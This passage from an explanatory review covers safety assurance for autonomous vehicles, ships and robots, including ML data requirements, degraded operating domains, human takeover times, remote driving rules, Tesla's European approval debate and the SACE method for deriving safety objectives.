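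Paterson and colleagues translate the three requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This standard measure combines missed objects, false detections and position errors. Because fewer errors of one kind can offset more of another in the combined score, the developers must justify the threshold against each requirement. The detector must also reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Three or four values for each condition give 1,728 combinations, and the example calls for data on every viable one.

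AMLAS asks for evidence of four properties in the data:

- **Relevance:** The data should represent the place and equipment in which the model will work. The example's images come from Germany, although the car is for British roads, so the developers remove signs that Britain does not use. That would not be enough on its own, because the remaining images still show traffic driving on the right.
- **Completeness:** The data should cover the stated conditions. The example has too few images of heavy rain, and the developers add synthetic ones. Any claim about heavy rain then depends partly on how realistic the artificial rain is.
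- **Accuracy:** The labels should be correct. Each box that marks a stop sign must contain the whole sign, even if something partly hides it.
- **Balance:** Each class should have enough examples. The developers merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class, which improves the balance but means that the detector cannot tell those warnings apart.

Verification uses data that the model's developers have not seen, with extra examples of difficult conditions. In the worked example, the testers increase simulated fog until the detector falls below its required score, which happens at 0.5 on the simulation's fog scale. If normal operation never involves fog that thick, the detector passes. Otherwise the developers must improve it or exclude such fog from the scope. To enforce that exclusion, somebody would have to convert 0.5 into a quantity that the car or its operator can measure.

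The trained model may change again when engineers install it, because a small computer in a car may need a compressed version that stores numbers less precisely. Paterson and colleagues would therefore repeat the verification on the final hardware. They would also monitor the system in service. During the deployment of a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, clinicians and engineers found that it could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the design work had missed.

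Researchers have applied AMLAS to uses including emergency braking, wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment. It still mainly covers supervised learning that finishes before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues do not primarily address generative models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to systems that learn from rewards. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that AMLAS, although it provides for monitoring, does not fully cover systems that keep learning in service. Such systems would need a way to renew their safety evidence as they change.

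### End-to-end driving models

The stop-sign example assumes that the car has a separate sign detector to test, but many newer driving systems don't have one. They use an end-to-end model, which turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. One reason for this design, *SafeDrive* (2026) explains, is that errors in a conventional modular system can pass from perception to prediction and then to planning. However, according to *Argus* (2025), end-to-end systems lack the explicit logic and safety boundaries of modular ones.

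Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that an end-to-end model must still contain the usual capabilities implicitly, because a car cannot avoid a cyclist without in some way sensing the cyclist and choosing a path. The capability model therefore still lists the same capabilities, but engineers have more trouble specifying their limits.

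End-to-end driving models sometimes give partial access to what they perceive. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses one such model, TransFuser++, which outputs obstacle detections and lane estimates as well as driving commands. A separate safety layer can use the detections, but they are weaker evidence of how well the model drives, because it might detect an obstacle correctly and still steer badly around it.

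In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) list the functions of SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator using camera images and instructions in ordinary language. One function is to process information from the camera "properly". They specify no distance or lighting conditions for it, so it would need more work before it could go into a capability model. Another function is to reject dangerous instructions, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse towards a pedestrian. Yu and colleagues argue that earlier safety-case methods for self-driving cars overlook hazards of this kind.

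The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) acknowledges that most published evidence for end-to-end driving consists of benchmark scores. A score averaged over many routes does not show how heavy rain must be before a car stops noticing cyclists. Developers can still test complete manoeuvres under each condition in turn and exclude the conditions in which the car fails. This would establish limits for the whole car, but it would take more driving than testing a detector on stored images and reveal less about why the car failed.

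### Carrying on with less

A system's capabilities may no longer match its scope after a sensor fails. Stopping at every fault would be simple but could strand passengers in a bad place. In 2018, Ian Colwell and colleagues proposed instead keeping the car within a "restricted operational domain", a part of the operational design domain (ODD) in which a degraded car can still drive safely. Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* describes an implementation for the University of Waterloo's research vehicle.

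In the design Nolte and colleagues describe, health monitors report the state of the car's systems to a manager, which works out which restrictions now apply. Another monitor checks whether the car is within them, and a supervisor selects the operating mode. Nolte and colleagues leave for later work how the driving software itself should use this information, for example to choose an easier route.

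The arithmetic of a shorter sensor range shows why a restriction can work. If a car travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and brakes at a constant rate *a*, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v² / 2a

to stop. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², a car that can see 60 metres ahead can stop for a stationary obstacle from 72 km/h. If its long-range sensor fails and it can see only 12 metres, the limit drops to about 29 km/h. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example without figures: a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors continues slowly to a safe location. An oncoming vehicle would call for a lower speed than this calculation gives.

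Osborne and Hawkins extended Colwell's idea to changes in the surroundings, alone or in combination with faults. Darkness may be harmless until the lights and the infrared camera fail too. York's guidance calls the result a reduced operating domain and offers three strategies, which it illustrates with a self-driving car that reaches emergency roadworks on a highway:

| Strategy | What the car does at the roadworks |
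|---|---|
| Narrow the scope | Keeps driving itself, at a lower maximum speed |
| Narrow the capability | Drives at up to normal speed but only keeps its lane, and the driver does the rest |
| Narrow both | Drives at a lower maximum speed and only keeps its lane |

The example treats a speed limit as part of the scope, although Osborne and Hawkins would elsewhere class restrictions on behaviour as safety requirements. Keeping the car off highways with roadworks would be a clearer case of narrowing the scope. Restricting the car to lane keeping also requires a driver ready to take over the remaining tasks, so it would not suit an empty vehicle.

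Removing a capability can itself create a hazard. If an autonomous insulin pump loses its connection to a patient's records, Hawkins and colleagues suggest preventing it from changing the infusion rate until the connection returns or a healthcare professional acts. But their hazardous scenarios include a pump that keeps the same rate while the patient's blood sugar rises. The restriction is safe only if somebody responds soon enough, so the developers have to check each reduced domain or capability against the hazards again.

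The choice of strategy also affects what developers must build. Ferreira and Fallahi distinguish a car that must continue driving after a fault from one that only has to stop safely. Continuing usually requires more working equipment, so a sensor that seems redundant in normal driving may be needed to complete the trip after a fault.

Brettin and colleagues base the full scope on what the system can still do in a degraded state. They consider a car that calls a remote driver to guide it through roadworks its automation cannot handle. If the connection fails halfway through, the automation may be unable to stop the car safely because it is already outside its own ODD. They would therefore allow remote driving only where a dedicated onboard system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, without the operator's help. The car would have to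 avoid some roadworks that a remote driver could guide it through on a good connection.

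## How far can a safety argument rely on human oversight?

A car that only keeps its lane through roadworks needs a driver to do everything else, and an insulin pump that has lost its connection needs a nurse to adjust the dose. Anyone who relies on human oversight in a safety argument has to show that the person overseeing the machine will notice the problem, understand it and act before it causes harm. The time available depends on the machine and its surroundings, and the person's response time depends largely on what they were doing when the alarm went off.

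### Levels of autonomy

Engineers often use a level of autonomy to describe how control is divided between a person and a computer. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels in 1978, while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time, and at level 10 it decides everything without consulting anyone.

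Carmakers use J3016, a scale from the engineering association SAE International:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Supervises all the time |
| 3 | Drives itself within its operational design domain (ODD) | Takes over when the car requests it |
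| 4 | Drives itself within its ODD and can stop safely without help | Nothing that safety depends on |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Nothing that safety depends on |

A system's level on either scale does not show whether the person can respond in time. A computer at Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 could wait a minute for a veto or only half a second, which is too short for a person to use it. Similarly, one level 3 car might give its driver 5 seconds' warning and another might give 50.

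*Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) summarises discussions among specialists from several industries, and so reports expert judgements rather than measurements. The specialists thought that levels of automation probably oversimplify what people do in highly automated systems. An operator may have fewer tasks, but the remaining ones can be critical to safety and demand much more attention. They also observed that when a system needs a person to take control, the person often has too little time to react.

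### The ship's time test

From the automation's deadline (T_DL) and the operator's maximum response time (T_MR), Rødseth and colleagues derive four arrangements for running a ship:

| Arrangement | Where the operator is | What the automation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator exclusive | At the controls all the time | Cannot be left alone at all |
| Operator assisted | Near the controls, with short absences | Can cope for a while, but cannot calculate how long |
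| Autonomous control | Away, but on call | Can calculate its deadline and sound an alarm early enough |
| Full autonomy | Not at the controls | Can handle every expected event |

Under operator-assisted control, the operator has to judge how long it is safe to be away. Autonomous control removes the need for that judgement, but only if T_DL is longer than T_MR.

Suppose a ship's sensors detect an obstacle 6 nautical miles ahead, and the gap is closing at 24 knots (24 nautical miles an hour). The ship will reach the obstacle in 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes. If the automation cannot avoid the obstacle by itself, T_DL is at most 15 minutes. That is plenty of time for a crew member who is awake and needs about one minute to respond, but a sleeping crew that needs about 20 minutes would be about five minutes too late.

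Better sensors could solve this problem, because detecting the obstacle more than 8 miles away would leave more than 20 minutes, but the cheapest solution may be to keep somebody awake. Slowing down may not be enough. If the obstacle is another ship and both are approaching head-on at 12 knots, halving one ship's speed reduces the closing speed only from 24 to 18 knots. That leaves exactly 20 minutes, and T_DL has to be longer than T_MR.

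Even 15 minutes overstates the time available to the crew, because T_MR ends when the operator is ready to act and a large ship then takes time to turn. If the turn had to begin four minutes before the collision, the deadline would be 11 minutes, and a sleeping crew would need the alarm when the obstacle was still more than 9.6 miles away. Rødseth and colleagues also describe their figures of one minute and 20 minutes as rough indications that depend on the ship's procedures, so an owner relying on either would need to time the crew in drills.

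The test has to hold throughout the operational envelope. Rødseth and colleagues define the envelope as a set of states, O, together with a "function mapping" that assigns the work to people, automation or both. The states cover conditions outside the ship, such as wind and traffic, and inside it, such as the health of its sensors. For each function, such as navigation, the designers divide O into ranges M₁, M₂ and so on, which must satisfy two conditions:

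- M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … = O
- M_k ∩ M_l = ∅ whenever k and l are different

Exactly one assignment therefore applies to each function in every state, so there should be no doubt about who is navigating. Rødseth and colleagues make clear in their text that no two ranges may overlap, although their formula for overlaps is weaker and rules out only states that belong to all the ranges at once.

Their example is a voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway. The return trip has 20 legs and port operations, which they reduce to six general use cases and eight assignments. For instance, navigating in port and navigating in dense traffic share an assignment because the operator controls the ship in both.

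When traffic becomes too dense for the automation, it requests help from an operator on shore and keeps control while it waits. If the operator does not respond by the deadline, the ship goes to a minimal risk condition, such as holding its position. Rødseth and colleagues also keep people involved because engineers can model wind and rocks but generally cannot predict what the person steering another ship will do in a complicated encounter.

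### How long drivers take to recover

Drivers usually have only seconds to take over, while a ship's crew has minutes. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a driver has been observed taking around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. That figure matches an experiment they cite, reported in *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014).

Forty-six experienced drivers took part in the experiment in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. They travelled along an 88 km motorway while the automation controlled the steering and speed. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least 10 seconds. Each time, the driver had to drive for a minute before the automation came back on.

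| Time since switch-off | What drivers did on average |
|---|---|
| 0–10 seconds | Made few steering corrections |
| 10–15 seconds | Corrected the steering much more, while the car's position in the lane varied more |
| 15–20 seconds | Looked back at the road centre, if looking away had caused the switch-off |
| 35–40 seconds | Settled into steady steering |

At the motorway's limit of 70 mph, a car travels about 1.1 km in 35 seconds.

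Hawkins and colleagues report the result fairly, although they give only the lower end of the range. But using 35 seconds as T_MR would be a mistake, because T_MR is a maximum and 35 seconds is the time the average took to settle. Merat and colleagues do not report how long the slowest driver took. Their participants were also unusually well prepared, having used the same simulator and automation in two earlier studies.

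The results cover fewer than the study's 46 drivers, but exactly how many is unclear. Merat and colleagues say that data were missing for 12 drivers and that they report on the remaining 37, but 46 minus 12 is 34. The degrees of freedom in their statistical tests imply that the second-by-second analysis covered 24 drivers for steering corrections and only 20 for lane position.

The figure could also understate how well drivers performed. They were already correcting the steering after about 10 seconds, and the analysis covered only the first switch-off in each drive, when there was no emergency. Thirty-five seconds is therefore a recovery time, and a driver might well brake for an obstacle much sooner. Merat and colleagues suggest that about 40 seconds might be the "comfortable transition time" that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, called for in 2013.

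Drivers did better when they could predict when the automation would switch off. After timed switch-offs, they kept their eyes on the road more steadily and made more of the small steering corrections that Merat and colleagues associate with good control. The difference in lane position was not statistically significant. Merat and colleagues concede that switching the automation off every six minutes would not be practical in a real car.

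Later simulator experiments also suggest that warning time and distraction affect how drivers take over. In one, 16 drivers had either 5 or 50 seconds' warning before they took over. With the longer warning, they controlled the car's speed better in the following minute and understood the situation better. In another, 26 drivers took over in non-urgent situations, and they took significantly longer if they had been reading a newspaper than if they had been watching the system. These experiments measured different things from the Leeds study, so they neither confirm nor replace its 35-second figure.

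A safety argument that relies on a driver taking over needs a precise definition of takeover time, because the times a driver needs to touch the wheel, steer steadily and understand the traffic can all differ. The definition also has to specify which drivers it covers, because a handover designed around the median driver gives half of all drivers less time than they need.

### Watching, practising and overriding

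Takeover experiments measure what happens after an alarm or a switch-off, but some safety arguments rely on people to notice the problem without either. Hawkins and colleagues consider this a weak safeguard because monitoring is dull and people often miss the moment when they should intervene.

Earlier studies at Leeds, which Merat and colleagues summarise, support this concern. As the level of automation rose, drivers looked less at the centre of the road and spent more time on other activities, such as watching a DVD. On a quiet road this did not harm their driving, and they paid more attention when traffic was heavy. But they performed worse when they had to take over, for example to change lane around an incident.

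Monitoring the driver can help. In the 2014 experiment, the automation switched off when drivers looked away. About half of them had learned by the third switch-off to keep their head and eyes forward, and only one triggered all nine possible switch-offs. A camera can therefore be used to train people to look at the road, but it cannot easily detect whether they are thinking about it. A driver who has learned to keep looking ahead may still be slow to recognise that the car is about to make a mistake.

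Supervisors may also lose their skills through lack of practice. Suppose a car needs help once every 10,000 km and its owner drives 15,000 km a year. The owner gets three chances to practise every two years. If engineers make the automation ten times more reliable, the owner will wait nearly seven years between interventions, and the next one will probably come in difficult conditions. Airline pilots have to keep their skills and certificates up to date, but Hawkins and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect the same of many other operators. Their paper gives no figures for how quickly skills fade, so a developer would have to measure this for the task concerned.

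People can also intervene when they should not. An operator who does not understand why a machine is slowing down might override it and cause the accident it was avoiding. Whether supervision improves safety overall depends on four probabilities:

- p, that the automation makes a dangerous mistake in a given situation
- c, that the supervisor catches such a mistake
- o, that the supervisor overrides automation that was acting safely
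- h, that such an override creates a danger

Supervision reduces the danger only if

p × c > (1 − p) × o × h

In an invented example, the automation makes a dangerous mistake in one situation in 10,000, and the supervisor catches 90 per cent of these mistakes. The supervisor therefore prevents 9 dangerous mistakes per 100,000 situations. The supervisor also wrongly overrides safe behaviour once in 1,000 situations, and 5 per cent of those overrides are dangerous, which adds about 5 dangerous overrides per 100,000 situations. Overall, the supervisor makes the system safer. But if engineers make the automation ten times safer and the supervisor behaves as before, the supervisor prevents only 0.9 dangerous mistakes per 100,000 situations while still adding about 5 dangerous overrides, so the system would be safer without the supervisor.

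Real supervisors might override the machine less often as they come to trust it, but they might also catch fewer of its mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues describe mistaken overrides but don't estimate how common they are. Still, a safety argument that includes the accidents supervisors prevent also has to include the ones they cause.

Distance makes oversight harder. Thieme and colleagues point out that an operator in a shore control centre lacks the sensations of being aboard the ship, which can reduce their awareness of what is happening. Operators can also lose track of whether they or the automation are in charge. The rule that exactly one assignment applies in each state formally defines who is in charge, but the operator still needs a display that makes this obvious.

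### When the operator cannot answer

Brettin and colleagues start from the problem that even an alert, well-trained remote operator can do nothing if the connection fails. Their rule is that people may operate a car remotely only where the car can reach a minimal risk condition without them. The rule covers two kinds of remote work defined in J3016. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes in real time. In remote assistance, a person gives the automated driving system information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage.

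Other researchers have tried to confine remote driving to places with a good connection, either by assessing each new region before allowing cars into it or by planning routes only through areas with sufficient network performance. Brettin and colleagues object that a manufacturer controls neither the mobile phone masts nor the number of people using the network. Even redundant connections cannot guarantee that one will work.

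The ship researchers' time test leads to much the same conclusion. If the connection may never return, T_MR is infinite and exceeds any finite deadline, so the vehicle must be able to bring itself to a state in which it can remain indefinitely.

Developers cannot count on the car's automated driving system to do this, because remote driving is mainly useful outside that system's ODD. Braking in a straight line is not reliable either. In an earlier simulation, several members of the same team varied how hard a disconnected car braked on an urban road and how quickly the driver behind reacted. They found that a rear-end collision was highly likely even when the car braked no harder than a human driver typically would.

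The dedicated onboard system that Brettin and colleagues propose would not need to finish the journey, so it should be easier to develop than a complete automated driver. Developers could also handle the connection through ordinary quality management, rather than show that it meets one of the car industry's formal safety integrity levels. If the connection only slowed down, the remote driver could reduce the vehicle's speed and continue.

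Brettin and colleagues accept that their rule limits how far remote driving can extend a car's ODD, because the onboard system has to work in the same roadworks or heavy rain that the main system could not handle. They suggest that exceptions for emergencies, such as rescuing people from a natural disaster, need further study.

Their proposal, a concept illustrated with a use case, mainly protects against faults and lost connections. A remote driver with a perfect connection could still misjudge a gap and cause a crash, because nothing would trigger the onboard system to intervene. The evidence on attention, skill and mistaken overrides therefore still matters.

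Brettin and colleagues judge whether a vehicle is inside its envelope by whether it can reach a minimal risk condition. They contrast this rule with the ship envelope of Rødseth and colleagues, which includes the operator's abilities. The two approaches differ less than this contrast suggests, because Rødseth and colleagues also have the ship go to a minimal risk condition if nobody responds, although they place those conditions outside the envelope.

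The ship approach works best where operators have many minutes to respond and stopping is not clearly safe. Rødseth and colleagues note that a ship at sea with a stopped engine may have no fully safe condition available, and in that case a trained crew with enough time could be a better safeguard than any automatic manoeuvre. The teleoperation rule suits city traffic, where a car can cause a collision before anyone understands what went wrong. A developer could also combine the two, using the time test to decide when an operator may leave the controls and the teleoperation rule to decide where an unanswered alarm would be tolerable.

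### Tesla's supervised driving in Europe

European regulators are arguing over Tesla Assisted Driving, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which has a very broad scope but depends on the driver for safety at all times. The system steers, controls the speed and starts manoeuvres by itself. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for use in the Netherlands after more than a year and a half of tests. RDW says that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible and must stay in control.

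Finland's transport agency, Traficom, says most approved systems that steer require the driver's hands on the wheel, although regulators could already approve hands-off driving on motorways. It says Tesla's system does not require the driver's continuous physical participation, and that its approval extends hands-off driving to cities and rural roads. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects to that extension in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026).

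Tesla argues that monitoring drivers with a camera can replace requiring them to hold the wheel. Tesla's *Article 39* sets out the exemptions the company sought from the United Nations rules for driver assistance. On highways, for example, the car would be able to start manoeuvres and would not ask the driver to hold the wheel, provided that it could monitor the driver visually. Tesla also argues that the existing rules stop the system from taking safe actions it has learned, and make it so inconvenient that fewer people would benefit from it. If drivers are safer with the system, restrictions that discourage them from using it lead to more accidents.

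RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* concludes that continuous and strict monitoring of the driver makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. RDW also monitors the cars in use. According to EVWire, RDW carried out more than 3,000 hours of its own testing and over 1,000 test runs, and used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe.

The test programme is substantial, but 1.8 million km is a short distance for measuring rare failures of supervision. Even if no driver had failed to prevent a serious crash in that distance, the data would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates higher than about one per 600,000 km, assuming such crashes occur independently and at a constant rate. RDW's comparison with other assistance systems may rest on other evidence, and ETSC has called for the evidence to be published. ETSC's *Questions regarding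 the Approval of FSD Supervised* also asks how the car assesses whether a driver's hands are available, and whether one hand is enough.

The most important objection is that drivers may come to over-rely on a system after the tests. In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, ETSC asks how RDW showed that over-reliance stayed under control "over months of ordinary use, not on a test track". ETSC argues that drivers become less attentive as a system appears more capable, and cites US investigators who linked over-reliance to two fatal crashes. It accepts that driver monitoring can reduce the problem.

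The Leeds experiment gives some support to both sides. Its drivers quickly learned to look ahead when looking away had a consequence, which supports Tesla's use of a camera. But each drove with the automation for only a few hours, so the result provides little evidence about a driver's attention after six months of commuting. The 35-second recovery time also does not apply directly to Tesla drivers, who are supposed to supervise continuously, because drivers in the experiment were free to look away for up to 10 seconds. In the ship researchers' terms, Tesla's system is "operator exclusive", meaning that the safety argument cannot assume any period in which the automation can manage without the driver, so the driver needs to be ready all the time.

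Nordic regulators asked whether that was realistic on their roads. *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (ARY News) quotes emails in which a Finnish official asked whether Tesla was really introducing hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h, and regulators wondered how the system would deal with moose. A Swedish investigator was surprised that it could exceed the speed limit. By June, Sweden's transport authority wanted the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed that ability, according to *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026).

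Speed matters partly because it reduces the time a supervisor has to react. If ice limits braking to 1 m/s², a car travelling at 80 km/h needs about 247 metres to stop once the brakes take hold. At 88 km/h, only 10 per cent faster, it needs 299 metres, and at 120 km/h it needs 556. A driver who notices a moose 300 metres away therefore has about two seconds to react at 80 km/h and almost none at 88, and cannot stop in time at 120.

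Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that Tesla has since made some concessions, tightening its driver monitoring and lowering the maximum by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. These changes strengthen the oversight and restrict the car's behaviour, but they do not reduce the kinds of road on which it may drive.

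France, previously one of the system's most prominent critics, announced on 4 December 2026 that it would vote for approval at a meeting on 15 December. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given. France has also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. If that monitoring recorded how often drivers failed to step in when needed, and how this changed over months of use, regulators could begin to answer ETSC's question with data.

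## How are safety objectives derived from the three together?

A developer may know where a car will drive, what it can do by itself and how closely a person will supervise it, but still not know how far it should stay behind a lorry. Similarly, the office robot's developers may not know what it should do when a chair blocks its corridor. York's SACE guidance sets out a procedure for working out the required behaviour from these three kinds of information. Hawkins and colleagues issued version 1.1 in July 2026, but mainly revised the verification stage, so the steps that produce safety objectives are essentially those of 2022.

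### Splitting the top claim

The argument starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. SACE splits this into one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it. The second claim covers unplanned excursions and periods when a person takes control.

The inside claim depends on two others. The developers must have sufficiently mitigated every hazardous scenario, and they must have designed the system to satisfy its "safe operating concept", the specification of safe behaviour. Both are necessary, because a developer could build a robot exactly to a specification that ignored glass doors.

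At several points the pattern also requires a separate argument about confidence. For example, the developers must justify their confidence that their list of hazardous scenarios is good enough. The list covers only hazards connected with autonomy, so engineers have to deal with other hazards, such as a battery fire, through ordinary safety analysis alongside SACE.

### Breaking a scenario into decisions

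For an office robot delivering a package, the analysts first decide where the scenario starts and ends, perhaps when the robot leaves the sender and when it reaches the recipient. They then list the steps in between. Some are "understanding points", which they write as yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is an obstacle in the planned path. Others are decision points, where the robot chooses what to do. For each step, the analysts check the model of the surroundings to see what the robot might encounter.

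Even a simple scenario can unfold in many ways. Osborne and Hawkins list twelve complications that could arise while a robot follows a planned path, including a blind corner, a flat battery, and two objects that trap the robot between them. If any of the twelve can occur together, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Osborne and Hawkins found such lists hard to manage as text and drew them as activity diagrams, which resemble flowcharts.

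At each decision point, the analysts tabulate the real state of the world, what the robot believes about it, and the option the robot takes. SACE gives the robot four options when there is an object in its path: carry on, carry on more slowly, change path, or stop and wait. Two real states, two beliefs and four options make 16 rows, although some of them are impossible. These six rows show the logic for a chair in a corridor:

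| Is a chair in the path? | Does the robot believe there is? | What the robot does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Goes round it, with enough room | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Carries on at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Stops and waits | No collision, but it may block the corridor |
| Yes | No | Carries on at the same speed | Collision |
| No | Yes | Stops and waits | It may block the corridor for no reason |
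| No | No | Carries on at the same speed | Safe |

Analysts using the table must also consider hazards that come from being too cautious. For example, a stationary robot could block a fire exit. Hawkins and colleagues don't include an imaginary object in their published extract for the robot, but they do in a roundabout example, where a car stops for a cyclist who isn't there and the driver behind runs into it.

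There is no column for human oversight, so analysts have to add it. If the robot can call a receptionist, "call for help" becomes a fifth option, and its outcome depends on how soon the receptionist arrives and what the robot blocks while it waits. Analysts also need more than one kind of information to judge the other outcomes. Whether going round the chair is safe depends on the width of the corridor, which belongs to the scope, and on how accurately the robot steers, which is a capability. Osborne and Hawkins report that they could derive meaningful safety requirements for their robot only by considering its surroundings, capabilities and tasks together.

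### From a hazardous row to an objective

The analysts turn each hazardous row into a hazardous scenario, which combines an operating scenario, a state of the environment and a decision. For the chair, the scenario would be that the robot is following a planned path, a chair is in the path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction.

Two of the collision rows have become one scenario because the robot's belief is no longer included. Hawkins and colleagues exclude beliefs because a false belief is only a possible cause of the failure. One objective can then cover both a robot that fails to detect the chair and a robot that detects it but drives into it anyway.

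Leaving beliefs out also makes the method easier to apply to end-to-end driving models. Engineers may be unable to determine such a model's beliefs, but they can see whether the car kept going. They would still have to define the list of options themselves, since a model that outputs steering and braking continuously does not select from a list.

The safety objectives that answer these scenarios go into the safe operating concept, together with the definition of "sufficiently safe" and any reduced operating domains, the narrower scopes for faults or bad conditions. SACE suggests a set of published sentence templates for writing the objectives. Here they are with invented examples for the office robot:

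| When the objective applies | Example |
|---|---|
| Always | The robot shall keep at least 0.3 m from people. |
| When an event occurs | When a person steps into its path, the robot shall stop. |
| While a state lasts | While it is carrying a package, the robot shall not exceed 1 m/s. |
| If something goes wrong | If its lidar fails in the dark, then the robot shall stop and call for help. |
| Where the system has a feature | Where the robot has a loudspeaker, the robot shall announce that it is about to reverse. |

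The templates make clear when an objective applies, but they don't define its terms. For example, it is unclear whether a person behind a glass wall counts as a person within 0.3 m. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a project dictionary that includes the terms used in the model of the surroundings.

Some objectives remain vague even when they follow a good template. In one SACE example, an insulin pump's alarms "shall not unnecessarily distract or disturb" nurses in intensive care. This is sensible, especially if the safety argument relies on nurses to respond to alarms, but a tester could not tell whether the pump had met the objective. A limit on false alarms per shift would be testable, as is SACE's objective that an autonomous excavator never exceed its maximum tilting angle.

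All these objectives concern behaviour observable from outside the robot. A requirement on the robot's brakes would not meet SACE at this stage, because the developers may not yet have decided how the robot will stop.

For York's own robot, the decision analysis produced objectives that centred on keeping a minimum distance from objects. Osborne and Hawkins then carried out a HAZOP, a method in which analysts apply guidewords such as "more" and "less" to each part of a system and ask what could go wrong. This led them to add requirements to detect moving objects within a set distance and to detect particular static objects that the sensors might miss.

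### Who decides what is sufficiently safe?

Hawkins and colleagues treat the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input that somebody else must supply, after considering the law, ethics and how much risk people will tolerate. The analysts need this definition as soon as they start judging outcomes. For example, if the robot notices the chair but only slows down, it still hits the chair, though more gently, and the analysts cannot tell from the table whether that is acceptable.

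For cars, an obvious approach is to compare the machine with a human driver. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which review the law and recommend reforms, asked about three such comparisons in a consultation that ran from December 2020 to March 2021. According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), 89 respondents answered the question:

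| Preferred standard | Respondents |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 |
| Safer overall than the average human driver | 24 |
| None of these by itself | 38 |

Few of those who replied to this consultation were members of the public speaking for themselves, although Hawkins and colleagues describe it as a consultation of the general public. According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2021), individuals made up 8 per cent of the 117 respondents to the whole consultation, carmakers, developers and fleet operators 20 per cent, and lawyers 16 per cent. Even a clear majority would therefore have been weak evidence of what the public would tolerate.

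The "average driver" includes people who are drunk, drowsy or disqualified, and one respondent, the law firm BLM, pointed out that a small minority of drivers is involved in most casualties. A car could therefore beat the average and still be worse than most drivers. An average can also hide a shift of risk from people inside cars to pedestrians and cyclists. Another respondent, the developer Five AI, warned, however, that it might be impossible to prove before deployment that a car meets a very high standard, which would delay the benefits of the technology.

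Measurement was a problem for all three options. To compare a car with "competent and careful" drivers, somebody has to identify those drivers and find out how often they crash. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA argued that nobody had ever been able to compare a new form of transport's accident rate with its predecessor's before the new one was in wide use. Others noted that automated cars will make different mistakes from people. A car that never gets tired but occasionally brakes for a shadow is hard to rank against human drivers.

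Parliament has since chosen a version of the first option. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and improving road safety in Great Britain overall, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. But in 2026 the government was still asking how to define and assess careful and competent driving, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

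Hawkins and colleagues mention another approach, judging a car in specific scenarios rather than by its overall average. This should share the risk more fairly, since good performance on motorways could not make up for poor performance around cyclists. HORIBA MIRA suggested combining the two. An assessor would compare the car's response to each incident with that of a competent driver, then compare its overall success rate with that of the average motorist. The second comparison would still need a lot of data, but engineers can work on the first before the car is in service.

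### A worked example: the following distance

One of SACE's objectives for a self-driving car is to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to have time to react if that vehicle suddenly brakes. Read literally, this is too weak, because a car can react in time and still fail to stop in time. To calculate this distance, SACE relies on *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye.

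"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses five rules of careful driving mathematically, starting with "Do not hit someone from behind." The model is intended to let engineers prove that a car follows the rules, because demonstrating safety through test mileage is slow. The paper estimates that supporting a claim of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

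The calculation assumes a bad case. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind takes some time to respond, and happens to be accelerating until it does. It then brakes more gently than the car in front until it stops. To avoid a collision, the gap at the start must be at least

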